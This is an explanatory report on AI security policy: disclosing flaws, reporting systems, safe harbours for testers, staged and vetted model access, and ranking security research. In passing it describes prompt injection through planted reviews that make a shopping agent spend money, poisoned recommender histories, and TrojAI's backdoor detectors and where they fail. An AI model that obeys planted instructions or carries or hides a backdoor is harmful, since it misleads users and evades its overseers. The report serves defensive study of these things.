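Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to withhold a result ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers often argue that withholding a result is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument as a guide for individuals, since everyone in a field could say the same.

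A team can also choose how much to publish, whether the basic finding, the detailed results, the code or a tool that anyone can run. The table applies this to three weaknesses. Its choices are judgements, and they would change if a remedy became quicker or cheaper.

| Weakness | Who has to act | What to publish early | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted reviews that make an agent spend money | The agent's developer | Nothing until payments have a limit | The wording that works |
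| Fake histories that tie an obscure product to a popular one | Every shop with a similar recommender | The pattern to look for | The program that writes the histories |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Thousands of companies and their staff | A warning, and the advice to call back on a known number | A ready-made cloning tool |

Warning people about the cloned voice is useful even though it has no patch. The remedy is a change in office procedure, and staff won't adopt one for a danger they have never heard of. The warning also gives fraudsters little new information. Shevlane and Dafoe stress that their framework covers only security, and that openness has other benefits, such as scientific progress and public oversight, that may outweigh some misuse.

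Research into a weakness can alarm other countries even if nobody publishes the results. If a government laboratory learns how to poison a foreign country's recommender systems, that country can't easily tell whether the laboratory means to protect similar systems at home or to attack the foreign ones. It may respond by starting its own programme, which then looks threatening to the first country. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

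Secret stocks of software flaws cause the same suspicion. In the United States, agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a developer about a flaw or keep it for spying and police work. Ablon and Bogart found low rates of rediscovery, which can support keeping some flaws secret, but they note that others may prefer disclosure whenever there is any chance of rediscovery. A government that wants its research to look defensive can test its own country's systems, let a civilian body run the work and publish the fixes. A secret attack programme would have to give up a lot to imitate these steps, though they do not prove good intentions.

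### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

Someone who finds a weakness in an AI product may not know whom to tell. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. The forms range from 7 fields, in the one OpenAI uses for security flaws, to 53, in the one from MITRE's ATLAS project. Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, and 9 allow some form of public disclosure. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

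Reporters want a form they can finish quickly, but engineers need enough detail to reproduce the problem. Most forms ask only for the name of the model, although Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, an interface for programmers and other companies' products. Only two forms ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, which developers need to know to decide what to fix first.

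Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and used their advice to build a common form. It works in four steps:

- The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children.
- The form then shows only the questions relevant to that kind of case. Six answers are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30 fields.
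- The software turns the answers into a standard file that other programs can read. Reporters can download it without leaving a copy on the server.
- If they wish, they choose recipients from a list of developers, security agencies and databases. The software suggests some of them from the products named in the report.

The last step is meant for flaws that affect many vendors. If planted reviews fool the language model behind Pannier's agent, they may also fool other shops' agents, and perhaps competing models. In tests with planted text, attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones. Without a shared form, the reporter must fill in a separate one for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors, so a company that the reporter forgets may never hear of the flaw.

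Telling everyone at once makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report, sending it to 30 recipients gives a 26% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>). A reporter could start with the developer of the affected model and a coordinator such as CERT, which can then bring in other companies as they are found to be affected. The reporter can wait until there is a fix before notifying the public databases.

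A coordinator also has to set a deadline, and some companies will miss it. Ozment cites a theoretical study which found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will fix it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for all users in a day, but nobody can recall copies of an open model from private computers, so flaws in those copies can last indefinitely. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the product's maker no longer maintains it, and old open models will contain many such flaws.

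Several organisations that would receive FLARE-AI's reports support it, and security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A developer could test this fairly easily by offering the new form to a random half of the visitors to its reporting page, then comparing how many finish a report and how long engineers take to reproduce each flaw.

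### Legal protection for testers

A better reporting form won't help if people are afraid to use it. Testing an AI product usually means asking it to do things its terms of service forbid, so testers may lose their accounts or be sued. Longpre and colleagues say that protecting good-faith researchers is essential and acknowledge that a reporting system doesn't settle who is liable.

The usual protection is a safe harbour, a written promise that the company won't sue or ban testers who follow its stated rules. Pannier's rules might require testers to use their own accounts, stop once they have shown the flaw, leave other shoppers' data alone and report within a week. Rules about conduct work better than a list of approved people because an unknown student can follow them. They also exclude blackmailers, who may call their work research, because copying data or demanding money would break the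 rules.

The promise has to cover account bans as well as lawsuits. An automatic filter may detect a hundred attempts at prompt injection and close the account long before any lawyer hears of it. Pannier could give registered testers a code that makes the filter refer their cases to a person.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Pannier can't stop the supplier of its language model from banning the same tester, so its contract with the supplier should cover testing too. Pannier's safe harbour can't bind prosecutors either. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits or apply in other countries.

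Some evidence is illegal to hold, whatever a company promises. A tester who shows that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by saving or sending one. Only one of the 12 reporting systems gave guidance on such material. FLARE-AI includes a question about it at the start. If the report involves such material, the system stops the ordinary report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

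### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and its developer can similarly decide who gets it first.

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published a copy to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays for software flaws often last about a month, whereas OpenAI's lasted several months.

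The copy showed that two capable students could reproduce the work, but not that an ordinary spammer could, and spammers gained more from a finished model than from knowing that someone could build one. OpenAI's plan had another weakness, which the comparison with software makes clear. When a researcher delays publishing a software flaw, the maker uses the time to write a patch. No patch could protect the internet from plausible text, so the value of OpenAI's delay depended on how others used the time, such as by building detectors.

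A team at the University of Washington took another approach with Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it. The team published the code but at first gave the largest versions of the model only to researchers who asked by email. This was an early form of differential access, which means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than everyone else.

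Proposals from 2025 extended the idea to AI models with hacking skills. The developer would make models with low-risk abilities widely available and encourage defenders to adopt them. For riskier abilities, it would check who the users are and monitor what they do. It would give the most dangerous abilities only to a small group of organisations, chosen by how much society depends on them and whether they can keep the tool safe.

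*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that Anthropic now sells in two forms. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for it. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's maker or a thief, so Anthropic judges the user as well as the request. This arrangement also makes every approved organisation a target, because a thief who steals its login gets the fuller version.

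The value of a head start depends on how much defenders can finish before attackers catch up. Suppose a software maker with early access to a model needs three months to find and fix a set of flaws, and half of the remaining unprotected customers then install the fix each month. If attackers get a comparable model in less than three months, the fix isn't ready. If they get one after four months, 50% of customers are still exposed, compared with 12.5% after six months. Getting customers to install fixes faster can therefore protect them as well as a longer head start would, and it doesn't require keeping a model from anyone.

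The best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so these numbers are plausible. Attackers also get around the restrictions. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre also said good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. For most organisations, then, installing updates matters more than getting the newest model early.

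A head start of a few months helps least with weaknesses that are slow to fix. A browser maker can send a fix to millions of people in a week, but a national bank may need a year to change how its staff confirm a customer's identity. By then, fraudsters will have equivalent tools.

Vetting also tends to favour organisations that are already well defended. A large security company has lawyers to complete the application and engineers to use the model. A rural hospital, a school or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither, although attackers will still reach them. Independent researchers are at a similar disadvantage, and the Brown students would probably have failed any test of institutional standing. If developers approve mainly organisations from their own and allied countries, defenders elsewhere will have to wait for the open models along with the attackers.

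Some of these groups can benefit without direct access. A vetted company could scan free software and send the maintainers finished patches, or test hospitals' networks as a service. The company has to supply good patches, because a volunteer who receives 500 machine-written reports without them is worse off than before. A developer can check whether its programme reaches these groups by recording how many flaws its approved users find, how many the maintainers fix, and how many of those fixes hospitals and schools install before an open model can find the same flaws.

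## Choosing which research to fund

A hospital can install a fix only if somebody has looked for the flaw. Companies pay for part of this research, but they have little reason to study weaknesses that mainly harm other people, so much of the research depends on governments and foundations. These funders and the researchers who advise them describe the research they want in agendas. Most agendas are lists of topics, and defenders can rarely work out what to fix from a topic alone.

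### What an agenda has to specify

"Study the security of recommender systems" could cover almost any project. To expose a weakness to people who can repair it, an agenda has to specify five things. For Pannier, they might be:

- a named system, such as the app's recommender;
- a question that could have a negative answer, such as whether giving new accounts a tenth of the normal weight makes planted histories at least five times as expensive;
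- the access the researchers need, which here is a copy of the click log and permission to retrain the model;
- a person able to act on the result, which here is the engineer who sets the weights;
- a date by which the result matters, such as 1 November, when Pannier stops changing its software for the Christmas season.

If the attack is only twice as expensive, Pannier can drop the rule and stop giving less weight to its genuine new customers. A project to "raise awareness of manipulation" has no result that would change anyone's plans. Access is often the hardest thing to get, as researchers found when they applied for platforms' internal data in Europe.

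The date and the responsible person in a research agenda matter because people put off security work. The National Research Council's *Toward a Safer and More Secure Cyberspace* (2007) lists warnings about insecure computers going back to 1973. It attributes the lack of action partly to decision-makers discounting uncertain future losses, which other people often bear. It contrasts this with the Y2K problem, in which programs that stored years as two digits could have failed on 1 January 2000. Everyone knew the deadline, and organisations repaired their systems on a large scale. Attackers don't announce a deadline, so the agenda's date has to come from an event on the defender's own calendar, such as a product launch or the next training run.

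### What earlier agendas led to

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), written after a workshop in Oxford, set out an early agenda with four groups of questions: what AI developers could borrow from computer security, when researchers should hold back results, how to promote a culture of responsibility, and which technical and legal measures might help.

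Much of what Brundage and colleagues raised in the first two groups is now ordinary practice. Developers employ red teams and take reports of flaws. They sell access to models without handing over the models themselves, and some give riskier versions only to vetted organisations. It is harder to say how much of this the agenda caused. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which held back GPT-2 a year later, so direct influence is plausible. But companies were already selling access to models in 2018, and they had commercial reasons to continue. The agenda included no specific product, owner or deadline, and Brundage and colleagues wrote that further steps would need commitment from others.

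The "digital vulnerabilities" agenda in information systems research is even broader. Ransbotham and colleagues proposed future work on online harassment, economic inequality driven by technology, internet-connected industrial equipment, and the ethics and bias of algorithms. Each is a separate field, so later research on any of them is little evidence of the agenda's influence. A better model for a funder is one of the studies they introduce, in which Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans to show that people tend to disregard a security warning that interrupts another task. This gives developers something specific to change, because software can detect quieter moments from mouse movements and show the warning then.

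CSET came closer to naming who should act. Its nine recommendations on disinformation address Congress, platforms, AI researchers, news organisations and schools. For example, it asked platforms to give vetted researchers enough access to find out how attackers can manipulate recommendation algorithms. X and Meta later closed tools that researchers had relied on, and the European Union created a legal right to internal data. A recommendation that depends on a company's goodwill needs another way to achieve its aim if the company refuses.

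The newest agendas put more weight on preparing society. RAND (2026) argues that resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, should be the central goal of AI policy. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) apply this idea to American critical infrastructure and find that AI adoption there is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a non-profit research lab whose agenda includes measuring benefits and harms and improving resilience.

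One of STABL's projects tests whether AI agents can conduct open-ended AI research, and it could produce a clear negative result. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents produced. The lab plans to repeat the test with newer models. Repeated tests suit a fast-moving technology better than a single study, because a negative result may not hold for newer models.

### Two completed programmes

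The American defence research agency DARPA set up Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences were brittle. Their developers had focused on individual attacks and tested the defences poorly. GARD looked for defences against broad classes of attack, such as stickers that make an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus.

The programme's official page, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, lists a testbed called Armory, a software toolbox, a dataset and training materials, all public. Armory lets researchers test a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. The toolbox should count only partly as GARD's achievement because, as DARPA (2021) acknowledges, other researchers created it before GARD developed it further.

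The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the program's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's central AI office, which could adapt them for the armed forces. The transfer is a good sign of adoption, but it doesn't show that anyone used the tools to change a weapon or an intelligence system. An auditor could establish that by counting the systems that military teams tested with the tools and the faults those teams then repaired.

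IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced its TrojAI programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. TrojAI looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an AI model shows only when a trigger appears. For example, if a system distinguishes soldiers from civilians, an attacker might train it to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

NIST supplied clean and backdoored models, and competing teams wrote programs to tell them apart. NIST ran the programs on models the teams had never seen and published the scores. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods that emerged. Weight analysis looks for odd statistical patterns in a model's internal numbers. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off bad behaviour. It takes far more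 computing but did better in the later rounds.

The hidden test models were a strength of the programme, but even they made the task too easy in one respect. In one round with language models, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time to qualify, although an attacker might accept one that works 80% of the time if it is harder to find. Four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in that round. When the evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models that included less reliable backdoors, results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing.

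Clean models also produced false alarms because of "natural" trojans. A model may learn by itself to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor from a model and be certain that it is gone, and that traditional detection methods are obsolete for the largest language models.

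TrojAI's teams had produced more than 150 publications by early 2025, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of the programme, used TrojAI data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. At that time, the programme manager, Kristopher Reese, hoped for a commercial antivirus product and an independent laboratory that would check models before the government bought them.

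The programme did what its funder had asked in 2019, but the technology changed while it ran. Its early rounds concentrated on image classifiers, and it could start on large language models only after Meta released LLaMA to researchers in 2023. It never evaluated AI agents or models with more than about seven billion parameters. A funder planning six years of work should therefore keep part of the money, perhaps a third, for systems that don't exist yet.

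The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a current British programme, began with £8.22 million of government funding announced in November 2024. The Pentagon requested about as much for GARD's last year alone. The laboratory's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, so some of the people who could use its results are involved from the start.

### Ranking projects

A funder with several well-specified proposals can compare them on five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5:

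- **Harm**: how much damage the attack would probably do.
- **Time**: how early the result would come. A 5 means well before wide use, and a 1 means that the technology is already entrenched.
- **Fix**: how likely the project is to produce a repair that someone can use.
- **Neglect**: how unlikely it is that others will do the work anyway.
- **Attacker help**: how much the published result would help attackers.

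The first four count in a project's favour and the last counts against it:

score = *a* × harm + *b* × time + *c* × fix + *d* × neglect − *e* × attacker help

where *a* to *e* are weights that express the funder's priorities.

A funder might compare four hypothetical projects. The recommender project would use a large shop's full data to find out whether an attacker needs a fixed number of planted histories or a fixed share of the log. The training-data project would test whether leaving out web comments protects a model from planted text. The agent project would apply strict tracking of untrusted data only to payments and deletions, to see whether the agent stays useful. The live-platform project would buy likes for a random half of 1,000 harmless posts and ask the platform how many real people saw the posts in each half.

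| Project | Harm | Time | Fix | Neglect | Attacker help | Equal weights | Harm × 3 | Neglect × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 15 | **19** |
| Training data | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 15 |
| Agent | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | **12** | 18 | 16 |
| Live platform | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | **20** | 18 |

The scores are judgements. The live-platform project gets a 5 for harm because manipulated feeds could affect elections, but a 2 for a usable fix because only the platform can change how it ranks its feeds. The agent project gives attackers little help because it studies a defence, but many companies already work on prompt injection.

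With equal weights, the agent project ranks first. A government that cares most about severe harm, and triples that weight, would choose the live-platform project. A small foundation that wants to fund work nobody else will do would choose the recommender project. The training-data project can't rank first under any weights. It beats the agent project only if harm and neglect are weighted heavily, and those weights put the live-platform project ahead of it. The funder can therefore rule it out without first agreeing on priorities, unless someone makes a good case for changing its scores.

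When scores are added, a severe harm can make up for a poor chance of fixing it. Multiplying the first four scores and dividing by the fifth avoids this. The agent project then gets 90, the recommender project 48, the training-data project 24 and the live-platform project 20. The live-platform project drops from first place under the harm weighting to last, because research that can't help solve a problem is a poor use of money, however severe the problem is. A funder could improve the project's ranking by getting the platform to agree beforehand to act on the result.

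Small differences in these totals mean little, because scorers can disagree widely. In the government-funded surveys, machine learning got 2 points one year and 12 the next. Several people should score each project separately, and if moving one score by a point changes the winner, the funder should treat the two projects as tied. The funder can then choose the cheaper one. Buying likes for 500 posts might cost a few thousand dollars, while retraining a large shop's recommender many times could cost hundreds of thousands.

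### Targeted projects or the whole system

Some researchers would object to comparing these projects separately. *Socio-Technical Ecosystem Considerations* (2023), an editorial in an engineering journal, argues that people who look only at the AI will misunderstand its role in security. It recommends research that covers people, organisations, laws and technology together, and lists 24 topics.

The objection has merit. A planted review can pass from Pannier's review store to a summary and then to a payment, even though each team has tested its own part and found it safe. An influence operation may likewise combine a language model, fake accounts, a recommender system and honest journalists. A study of only one of these could miss the easiest place to disrupt the operation.

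The drawback is that nobody owns the whole information system. A project to understand it has no natural end, and almost any finding would fit. One of the six papers in the editorial's own special issue suggests a way around this. Godage and colleagues tested how well people spot a morphed photograph, which blends two faces so that both people might use one passport. Experienced examiners missed many of the fakes, and four automatic detectors did better. The study deals with people as well as software, but it concerns one task and could have found that the examiners did well.

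A funder can apply the same approach to a longer chain by extending Pannier's test of planting a harmless claim in a review. Researchers could follow the claim through test copies of a shop, a search tool and an agent, and record where it stops. The agent's developer has less to worry about if the summariser drops the claim nine times in ten, while a claim that survives every step shows each owner which step to repair.

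The National Research Council opposed concentrating money on a few chosen topics because nobody can predict which ideas will work against a varied threat. It preferred to support a wide community of researchers and judge each proposal on its merits. In 2005 a presidential committee reported that the main American programme for unclassified basic research on computer security funded about 8% of proposals, compared with 25% across its parent agency. The programme's rate rose to about 12% in 2006 and 20% in 2007, but in 2006 it did so by funding no research centres and giving successful projects much less than they had requested. The Council concluded that federal funding was still seriously inadequate.

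TrojAI offers some evidence for funding a broad range of research. Its evaluators found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, presumably because the teams had made different mistakes. A funder can rank proposals and still support a broad range if it spends most of its budget according to the ranking and keeps the rest for proposals that score badly because nobody yet understands the problem.

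### The case for resilience

Kapoor and colleagues raise a more basic challenge. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defenders can't rely on keeping them from attackers or on making every model behave safely. They favour a broad set of defences, and argue that resilience is the most neglected of them and must now become central. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposed resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

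Resilience can work against attacks nobody has found. Calling back on a known number defeats a cloned voice whichever model produced it, whereas fixing a flaw in one voice generator would leave the others available to attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has observed that good ordinary security also stops most current attacks that use AI.

But preparing everyone is expensive. Suppose a developer can block one kind of attack for $1 million, while 10,000 companies would each have to spend $5,000 on new procedures, or $50 million in total. If the two measures work equally well, the procedures are better value only if they protect against more than 50 kinds of attack. A callback rule might easily do that because it also stops frauds that involve no AI, but training staff to recognise one chatbot's mistakes would not.

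The choice between funding targeted testing and funding resilience depends largely on whether one owner can repair the weakness for everybody. Few options are better than targeted testing when one owner can, as with a browser agent that opens local files. Money for resilience should achieve more when the weakness lies in thousands of offices, or in open models that nobody can recall.

A funder that asks for "resilience" may get proposals for different kinds of work. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on the views of more than 50 experts, who did not entirely agree on the meaning. People who manage backups use the word to mean restoring what an agent has deleted, while people who manage infrastructure use it to mean not depending on a single model.

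The five requirements help here too. An electricity company could run an exercise in which its AI tool gives wrong forecasts of demand, without telling the control-room staff when the errors will start. It would test whether they notice within 30 minutes and can run the grid without the tool. The exercise has a named system and a question whose answer could be no, and the control-room manager can act on the result before winter. The exercise would measure resilience and might also reveal a vulnerability.

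Research on weaknesses can also show which preparations are worth making. If tests show that bought likes don't affect a platform's ranking, election officials can spend less time on them and more on real volunteers who coordinate their posts.

### How a funder could tell whether a programme worked

Publications are easy to count, but a paper can describe an attack without anyone fixing the weakness behind it. The National Research Council warned of a large gap between a successful demonstration and widespread use. It did not expect research alone to make a substantial difference, and wanted the government to keep following up on its research agenda. Basic facts were also missing at the time. The presidential committee of 2005 could say only that DARPA had spent between $40 million and $150 million on cybersecurity research in 2004.

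A funder should record a baseline before the work starts. For the agent project, the baseline is the share of attacks that succeed, the cost of a successful attack, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. A year after the project ends, an independent team with the same budget should try adaptive attacks on the product. If successful attacks cost more and the agent is still useful, the fix has probably worked. The funder should also check that the fix is in the product customers use, because a developer may have tested it but never released it.

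Shops may become harder to manipulate for reasons other than testing, such as a better model from a supplier. To measure the effect of testing, the funder could offer free tests to 40 shops and choose 20 at random to receive them in the first year. If an attacking team with a fixed budget then manipulated 15 of the 20 untested shops and 5 of the 20 tested ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The other 20 shops would get their tests in the second year, so none would miss out permanently.

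This design wouldn't work for a programme aimed at one platform or one intelligence agency. For such a programme, the funder can ask the people who received the findings what they already knew, what they changed and when they would otherwise have changed it. Their answers will be less reliable, since a company may not admit that outsiders found something it had missed. The funder should therefore ask for dated repair records.

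A negative result is a success if it changes a decision. If the recommender project shows that an attacker needs a million planted histories to move one product in a large shop's recommendations, the shop can cancel an expensive detector. If every project in a programme confirms the danger it set out to study, the funder may have chosen only questions whose answers everyone expected.
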